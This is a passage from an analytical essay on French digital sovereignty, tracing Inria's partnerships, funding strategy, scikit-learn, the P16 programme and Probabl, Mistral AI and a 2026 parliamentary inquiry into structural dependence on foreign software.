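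In the April interview, he cited Inria's new agreement with La Poste, the state-owned postal company, to work on secure everyday digital services as an example of the partnerships he preferred. He said it sent a different message from signing with a tech giant intent on cutting out the intermediaries in every value chain. He divided the digital world into actors, who develop and control infrastructure, and spectators, who use it. He thought a country goes from spectator to actor by carrying out real projects.

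Inria was nevertheless working with tech giants at the time. It had started a joint research centre with Microsoft in 2005 and inaugurated it in January 2007. On 21 June 2018, six days before Sportisse's appointment, Microsoft (2018) announced a new phase for the centre, which then had more than 50 researchers from the two partners and 25 doctoral students and postdocs. He inherited the partnership, but it continued under him. Microsoft Research's *Inria Joint Center* (2021), a page created two months before the hearing and last updated in March 2024, lists eleven active projects and several Inria managers on the centre's board.

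Some of these projects plainly suited Microsoft. One developed tools for its HoloLens headset, and another worked on machine-learning algorithms for the cloud, where Microsoft sells computing power. But the centre also did work that fits Sportisse's idea of critical software. Its Everest project built cryptographic components for secure internet connections and proved mathematically that they were correct. Developers can use these components to replace the ones in existing software.

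Sportisse was more directly involved with PRAIRIE, a Paris AI institute that Inria runs with the research agency CNRS, the Institut Pasteur and two universities. He attended its opening in October 2019. The Université de Paris' *Inauguration de PRAIRIE* (2019) lists sixteen participating companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft and Uber, as well as French companies such as Valeo, Engie and the carmaker PSA. Apple was the only GAFAM company missing. Inria was still a partner when a successor institute opened in June 2025, and PR[AI]RIE–PSAI (2025) thanked Google DeepMind and Meta among its supporters.

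These partnerships do not make Sportisse a hypocrite, because PRAIRIE promised to share its basic research freely with scientists everywhere, and Inria could not choose its corporate partners alone. He had also told the deputies that he wanted more movement of people between research and industry, which such partnerships provide. But the contrast with La Poste made Inria's position sound more consistent than it was. He had changed which companies came first in Inria's own strategic agreements, while American companies kept their access to many of the same researchers through joint institutes.

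### Shared roadmaps instead of calls for projects

Sportisse's main advice to the deputies was about public funding. Funders often issue a call for projects, choose among the applications and pay the winners for a few years. He said that nobody builds digital sovereignty through one call after another. Researchers all need money and will shape their proposals to fit any call, so he urged politicians to distinguish opportunistic bids from a real commitment by organisations that have agreed on a plan.

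Sportisse preferred technology roadmaps, in which partners from several countries commit to concrete results within a few years. He did not think a state could plan digital technology as it had planned rockets or nuclear weapons, because so much depends on entrepreneurs and open communities. But he thought some planning was all the more necessary because so many laboratories, universities, start-ups and companies were involved and they were badly coordinated.

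His main European partner was the DFKI, Germany's research centre for AI. Inria and the DFKI were drawing up joint roadmaps, which he wanted to go as far as an agreement on critical software infrastructure. He also mentioned quantum computing and cybersecurity as subjects for European plans. Inria's centre in Nancy was already working on cybersecurity with researchers across the border in Saarland.

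He also had high hopes for the European Innovation Council, an EU body that supports new technologies and start-ups. It was officially launched on the morning of the hearing, after a two-year pilot. Sportisse was not a neutral judge, because he had helped design the council in 2018 and joined its advisory board, where he served from 2019 to 2023, according to a later speaker biography for the Adopt AI conference. He told the deputies that the council fully accepted its role as a tool of European technological sovereignty and that it spread the risk of backing new companies across European countries.

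His complaint about calls for projects is fair for software, which needs maintenance long after a grant runs out. But PRAIRIE came out of a government call, and six years later the same five institutions were backing its successor. A call can start something lasting if the state keeps funding it. Roadmaps also carry a risk that Sportisse did not discuss at the hearing, since the established institutions that write them, like Inria and the DFKI, may leave little room for newcomers. He seems to have understood the general danger. In his essay, he praised France 2030 for accepting that some research would fail, and warned against staying on a false trail to protect funding and established positions.

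## From scikit-learn to publicly funded AI commons, 2022 to 2026

Sportisse told the deputies in March 2021 that France was lucky to have scikit-learn and had to keep supporting it. In May 2022 the government gave Inria a broader mission, to develop and maintain open software for every stage of work with data and models. Caulier (2025) reported in *Software Heritage et Scikit-learn, ou la « bibliothèque d’Alexandrie » du code source* that the mission led to a public programme, P16, whose commercial side is a new company, Probabl. This is a fairly good test of Sportisse's argument about toolkits, because scikit-learn is one that France did lead.

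### What scikit-learn does

Scikit-learn is a library for the programming language Python, a collection of ready-made tools that programmers can call from their own code to find patterns in data that fits in a table. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to return within a month of going home. It has a table of 10,000 past patients, with one row each, columns for things like age and number of earlier stays, and a last column showing whether the patient came back.

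The hospital's analyst sets 2,000 rows aside and uses the other 8,000 to train a decision tree, a method that repeatedly splits the table in two. The program tries many splits and finds that the number of earlier stays separates the patients best. Of the 1,000 patients with three or more earlier stays, 300 came back, compared with 350 of the other 7,000. The tree gives the first group a risk of 30% and the second a risk of 5%, and it can go on to split each group by age or anything else in the table. The analyst then checks its predictions against the rows she set aside. If they are poor, she can switch to another method by changing a line or two, because most of the methods in scikit-learn use the same commands.

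In The Innovator's mid-2024 article *Can Europe Compete On AI?*, Probabl's chief executive, Yann Lechelle, called scikit-learn ideal for "everything that looks like a spreadsheet". He named health as its main use, followed by work such as fraud detection, logistics and forecasting.

But developers don't train large language models with it, because that means spreading the work over thousands of specialised chips. PyTorch can do this, while scikit-learn includes only some small neural networks. So although people had downloaded scikit-learn more often than PyTorch by the start of 2025, OpenAI built ChatGPT on PyTorch. (Automated systems also account for many downloads, which makes them a poor count of users.)

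This doesn't make scikit-learn obsolete. Lechelle argues that language models either can't handle tabular data or do so very inefficiently. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the download figures give his argument some support. They rose from 1.5 billion in mid-2024 to more than 2.5 billion in late 2025, while generative AI was spreading.

### Why such a popular library was hard to fund

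A French data scientist started scikit-learn in 2007, according to French Tech Journal's *Can Probabl.ai Catalyze Open-Source Innovation in Machine Learning?*, and it launched publicly in 2010. Inria's researchers and engineers did much of the work, but volunteers also contributed from the beginning. By 2025, more than 2,900 people had contributed and over a million other software projects depended on the library. About 3% of downloads came from France, compared with 25% from China and 22% from the United States.

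Gaël Varoquaux, an Inria researcher who has worked on scikit-learn for more than a decade, explained in 2024 why this success brought in so little money. People get rich from software, he wrote, by locking customers in, selling access to data or keeping some other advantage over competitors, and a good open-source library rules all of this out. Users can easily install it or stop using it. Other companies can also build paid products on it without contributing anything, as he said was the case with Splunk and SageMaker, both American products. He also thought that scikit-learn was nearly invisible to senior managers because it never appeared in their budgets.

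France led scikit-learn but never supported it alone. The project relied first on research grants and then on sponsorship. The Innovator lists as sponsors the insurers AXA and BNP Paribas Cardif, the fashion house Chanel, and two software companies, Hugging Face and Dataiku. Both software companies have French founders and headquarters in New York. One of the first things Probabl's team did was apply to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the American charity of Facebook's founder and his wife, for money to pay a scikit-learn developer at another company.

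Inria has produced other lasting software. Its researchers released the programming language OCaml in 1996, and the trading firm Jane Street still runs much of its business on it. In 2016 Inria launched Software Heritage, an archive meant to collect and preserve all publicly available source code. By January 2025, Caulier reported, it held some 22 billion items from 340 million projects and was doubling about every two years. Researchers use it to check that code is intact and to trace who wrote it first, and AI developers use it to train language models. Both projects have long outlived Inria's usual four-year research cycle, so the institute can sustain software when it makes an exception to that cycle.

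### P16 and the move to Probabl

By Varoquaux's account, the government first approached Inria about three years before he wrote, around the time of Sportisse's hearing. The government wanted France to keep some technological autonomy over sensitive data, and it promised tens of millions of euros for a "data-science commons" built around scikit-learn. But it also wanted a plan for the project to cover its own costs, with backing from private investors. Varoquaux admitted that he was not good at this, and he and his colleagues turned to Lechelle, who had run the French cloud company Scaleway.

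P16 officially started on 12 September 2024, with Probabl as its strategic partner, according to SCAI's *Launch of P16 "Sovereign digital commons for data science"* (2024). It is named after measure 16 of the national AI strategy. P16's director, Souihel (2025), explains in *P16* that Inria leads it for five years.

According to a P16 presentation (2025), the programme's staff look for promising libraries, assess them and hire engineers to make them sturdier. The company Probabl then turns libraries into products suitable for companies and sells related services. A library's developers can apply for P16's support, but they have to show that the library meets an industrial need, fits P16's other work and would strengthen France's and Europe's position in AI. On the last point, the assessors look at who governs the library and who its competitors are, which is very close to Sportisse's 2021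 question of who steers a toolkit. The first projects deal mostly with cleaning data, analysing time series and measuring how certain a prediction is. One combines machine learning with language models, but none is an attempt to build a rival to PyTorch.

The France 2030 plan set aside €32 million for developing and maintaining open-source tools, and Probabl was to receive part of it. This is probably all or most of P16's budget, though The Innovator doesn't connect the two. The sum is substantial for a few libraries but tiny compared with the €1.5 billion a year that the French public sector spends on software from outside Europe, according to the deputy Cyrielle Chatelain's report for a parliamentary inquiry (Chatelain, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*).

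In February 2024 the whole team developing scikit-learn at Inria moved to Probabl. Varoquaux stayed at Inria. He spends a tenth of his time advising the company without pay, but holds a small founder's stake in it.

The case for the move is that a company can hire more freely than a research institute and sell things that an institute shouldn't. A few months later, Probabl had nine people working on open source and was prioritizing eight libraries, including tools for measuring a model's fairness. The move also fits Sportisse's relaxed view of researchers who leave for French companies. But Inria lost the whole team at once, and its influence over its best-known software now depends on a contract and whatever say public shareholders have in the company.

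Germany has chosen a simpler arrangement. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, which dates from 2022 and has a budget of €25 million, pays the maintainers of important open-source software under contract, so they don't have to find investors or invent a product. Chatelain reports that open-source developers like the German model very much, partly because contracts leave them more independent than subsidies would. France could have paid for scikit-learn in the same way, but it asked for private money and now has to worry about what the investors will want.

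### Who controls Probabl

Probabl had raised €18.5 million by late 2025, according to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*. The first €5.5 million came from investors including Mozilla Ventures, which belongs to the American organisation behind the Firefox browser. The venture capital firm Serena and the investment manager Capital Fund Management, which uses scikit-learn, led a second round of €13 million. Mozilla Ventures and French Tech Souveraineté, a state fund run by Bpifrance, also invested in that round.

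Probabl's founders tried to protect its mission from the start. They divided the share structure and the board into three groups, or colleges: outside investors, founders and employees, and public institutions. The bylaws commit the company to open source, and Varoquaux promised that it would not use "open core", a model in which a company gives away a basic version of its software and charges for the complete one.

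Probabl makes its money from training, certification, support and a product called Skore, which helps teams of data scientists work together. Lechelle planned to release Skore commercially in early 2026, after trials with a bank, a drug company and a luxury goods company. Customers who stop paying can go back to the free software. Probabl uses this reversibility, which Sportisse hardly mentioned in 2021, as a selling point.

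These safeguards are better than most start-ups have, but they don't remove the temptation. If Skore sells slowly, investors will press for more engineers on Skore and fewer on scikit-learn, which can happen without making any code proprietary. Large customers will also pay more readily for features that the free library lacks. Varoquaux wanted the paid features to be things that open-source developers rarely bother with, such as access control in big organisations. That boundary is sensible, but the company has to keep to it every time it plans its next year. Varoquaux only hoped that the three colleges would hold the company to its mission.

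He and Lechelle both take Red Hat as their model, an American company that made a great deal of money from the free operating system Linux while helping it to spread. The choice isn't entirely reassuring, because IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019. Chatelain now lists both companies among the American suppliers on which French ministries depend, though the ministries depend more on Oracle and VMware. Public money and a French founding team would not by themselves stop Probabl from being bought too. Chatelain proposes that digital companies repay their start-up subsidies and research tax credits if they sell themselves to a non-European buyer, which would at least make such a sale more expensive.

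If Probabl did change course, anyone could fork scikit-learn under its permissive licence. As with PyTorch, the difficulty would be that many of the people who know the code best work for the company. Lechelle calls Probabl the library's "official and exclusive operator". Neither he nor Varoquaux explains who owns the scikit-learn trademark, which matters because a fork might have to give up the name that users trust.

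### Language models and Mistral

Scikit-learn does not give France a position in language models, so Europe's standing in that field depends largely on Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023. Mistral became known for its open-weight models, but in early 2024 it disappointed some supporters by withholding the weights of a new model, Mistral Large, and distributing it through Microsoft, which had taken a stake in the company. A year later its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, promised a renewed focus on open source to compete with China's DeepSeek, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*.

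Mistral remains an exception in Europe. At a French parliamentary committee hearing in May 2026, the presiding deputy, Isabelle Rauch, told Mensch that all his main competitors were from outside Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

Nobody can switch off a model that a French hospital or ministry has downloaded, so this is less alarming for them than it sounds. Chatelain cites the sudden loss of access to an Anthropic model as one reason to prefer European suppliers, and a downloaded model from any country would give some protection against that. But users would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version. Sportisse's point about toolkits applies even more strongly here, since training a new model costs far more than maintaining a copy of a library.

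The French state is tying itself more closely to Mistral. It plans to give a million civil servants an assistant that runs on the company's models, and the armed forces ministry already uses them. Chatelain points out that American funds are among Mistral's shareholders and that nothing guarantees the company will stay French. She wants the state to hold a "golden share", which would let it block certain decisions, such as a change of ownership.

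Chatelain also objects to how loosely AI companies use the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative, an American association that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published one for AI in 2024. Developers must describe their training data in detail and say where others can get whatever is available, but they don't have to release all of it. Many models that people call open source only have open weights. Some free-software campaigners think even this definition is too weak, because outsiders still can't reproduce the model. Chatelain wants France to enforce it anyway, in court if necessary.

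### Sportisse's silence and Inria's new role

No detailed public statement by Sportisse about P16, Probabl, generative AI or Mistral has come to light from 2022 to 2026. He may well have made some in speeches or interviews, which are harder to find than parliamentary records. A conference programme listed Inria's chief executive as a speaker on a Franco-Chilean AI centre and international cooperation during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview about the summit, two of his colleagues spoke for the institute, AI programme director Fabien Le Voyer and scientist Karteek Alahari, but their views can't be taken as his. His arguments from 2020 and 2021, which predate ChatGPT, therefore cannot be updated here.

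In 2024 the state created an agency to steer national research programmes in digital science and put Inria, under Sportisse, in charge of it, according to Inria (2025). The agency is meant to develop a long-term view with universities, other institutes and companies, and to coordinate French programmes with European ones. By December 2025 it had eight programmes supporting France 2030, in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing, and two that cut across fields. Inria also coordinates the research part of the national AI strategy. In 2025 it joined the working group that prepared a state observatory of digital dependence, according to Vie publique's *Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique*.

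This is much closer to the shared roadmaps Sportisse wanted in 2021 than to a succession of calls for projects. It also gives Inria an awkward double role, because it now helps set the direction of research in which its own teams compete with others for money and people.

### What parliament and Brussels proposed in 2026

Philippe Latombe, who had questioned Sportisse in 2021, chaired the inquiry that led to Chatelain's July 2026 report. He thought France had not really made progress since 2021. The inquiry did not hear Sportisse, but it heard Henri Verdier, the former digital ambassador who now runs Inria's foundation, as well as Lechelle and Nataliia Bielova, one of the Inria researchers behind the DESIRE protocol.

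Chatelain goes further than Sportisse did on public purchasing. She wants open source, including AI tools, to be compulsory in the contracts of ministries, state agencies and public companies by 2030, and thinks the public sector could save about €1 billion a year in licence fees. She also proposes a foundation to maintain the open-source components of the state's own digital tools, funded by two public banks, Bpifrance and the Caisse des dépôts. Inria would not run the foundation. For Inria's own work, she asks only that the state give Software Heritage more support, so that it depends less on private funders.

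Chatelain is more optimistic than Sportisse about what a licence can do, and writes that free software is by definition exempt from any risk of lock-in. The deputy Vincent Thiébaut, who has worked with such software, disagreed when the inquiry discussed the report. He said that users who can't change the code themselves depend on a contractor or an in-house team, and he put the cost of outside help at €600 a day or more. Thiébaut is right, and Chatelain's own evidence supports him. She describes how Microsoft bought GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source development, and gained a strong position over code that it didn't own. The two public bodies that have gone furthest in replacing American software, the gendarmerie and the tax administration, both have large technical staffs, which is good evidence for Sportisse's view that skilled people come first.

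France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up a consortium for digital commons at the end of 2025. One of its first subjects is an operating system for office computers, a field in which Sportisse had wanted France to invest again. Such a system would not have helped StopCovid, which needed control over phones. Verdier told the inquiry that the consortium would have only a few million euros. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a digital sovereignty package that includes a Cloud and AI Development Act. Chatelain wants the final law to require public bodies to keep sensitive data with cloud providers that are immune from foreign law. She also wants a preference for European software, which EU purchasing rules did not allow when she wrote.

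In 2026, France's council on AI and digital affairs, CIANUM, asked how the state, private companies and digital commons could work together on sovereignty instead of competing. P16 and Probabl are one answer because they combine all three in a single arrangement, but they are too new to show whether it will last.

Critics of such plans often object, correctly, that full technological independence is an illusion. This is a strong objection to promises to replace every American product. It is a weaker objection to Sportisse's position, since in 2021 he asked for a leading role in at least one AI platform and for enough skilled people to have a choice. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, shows how partial control can work. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, told the inquiry that Signal rents servers from the big American companies because it can't afford its own worldwide network, but encrypts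 messages so that those companies can't read them. Encryption can't stop a company from switching off its servers, though, just as ROBERT couldn't stop Apple from limiting Bluetooth. The objection therefore does apply to Sportisse's broader claim that France must master critical software infrastructure, because he never said how much of it would be enough.
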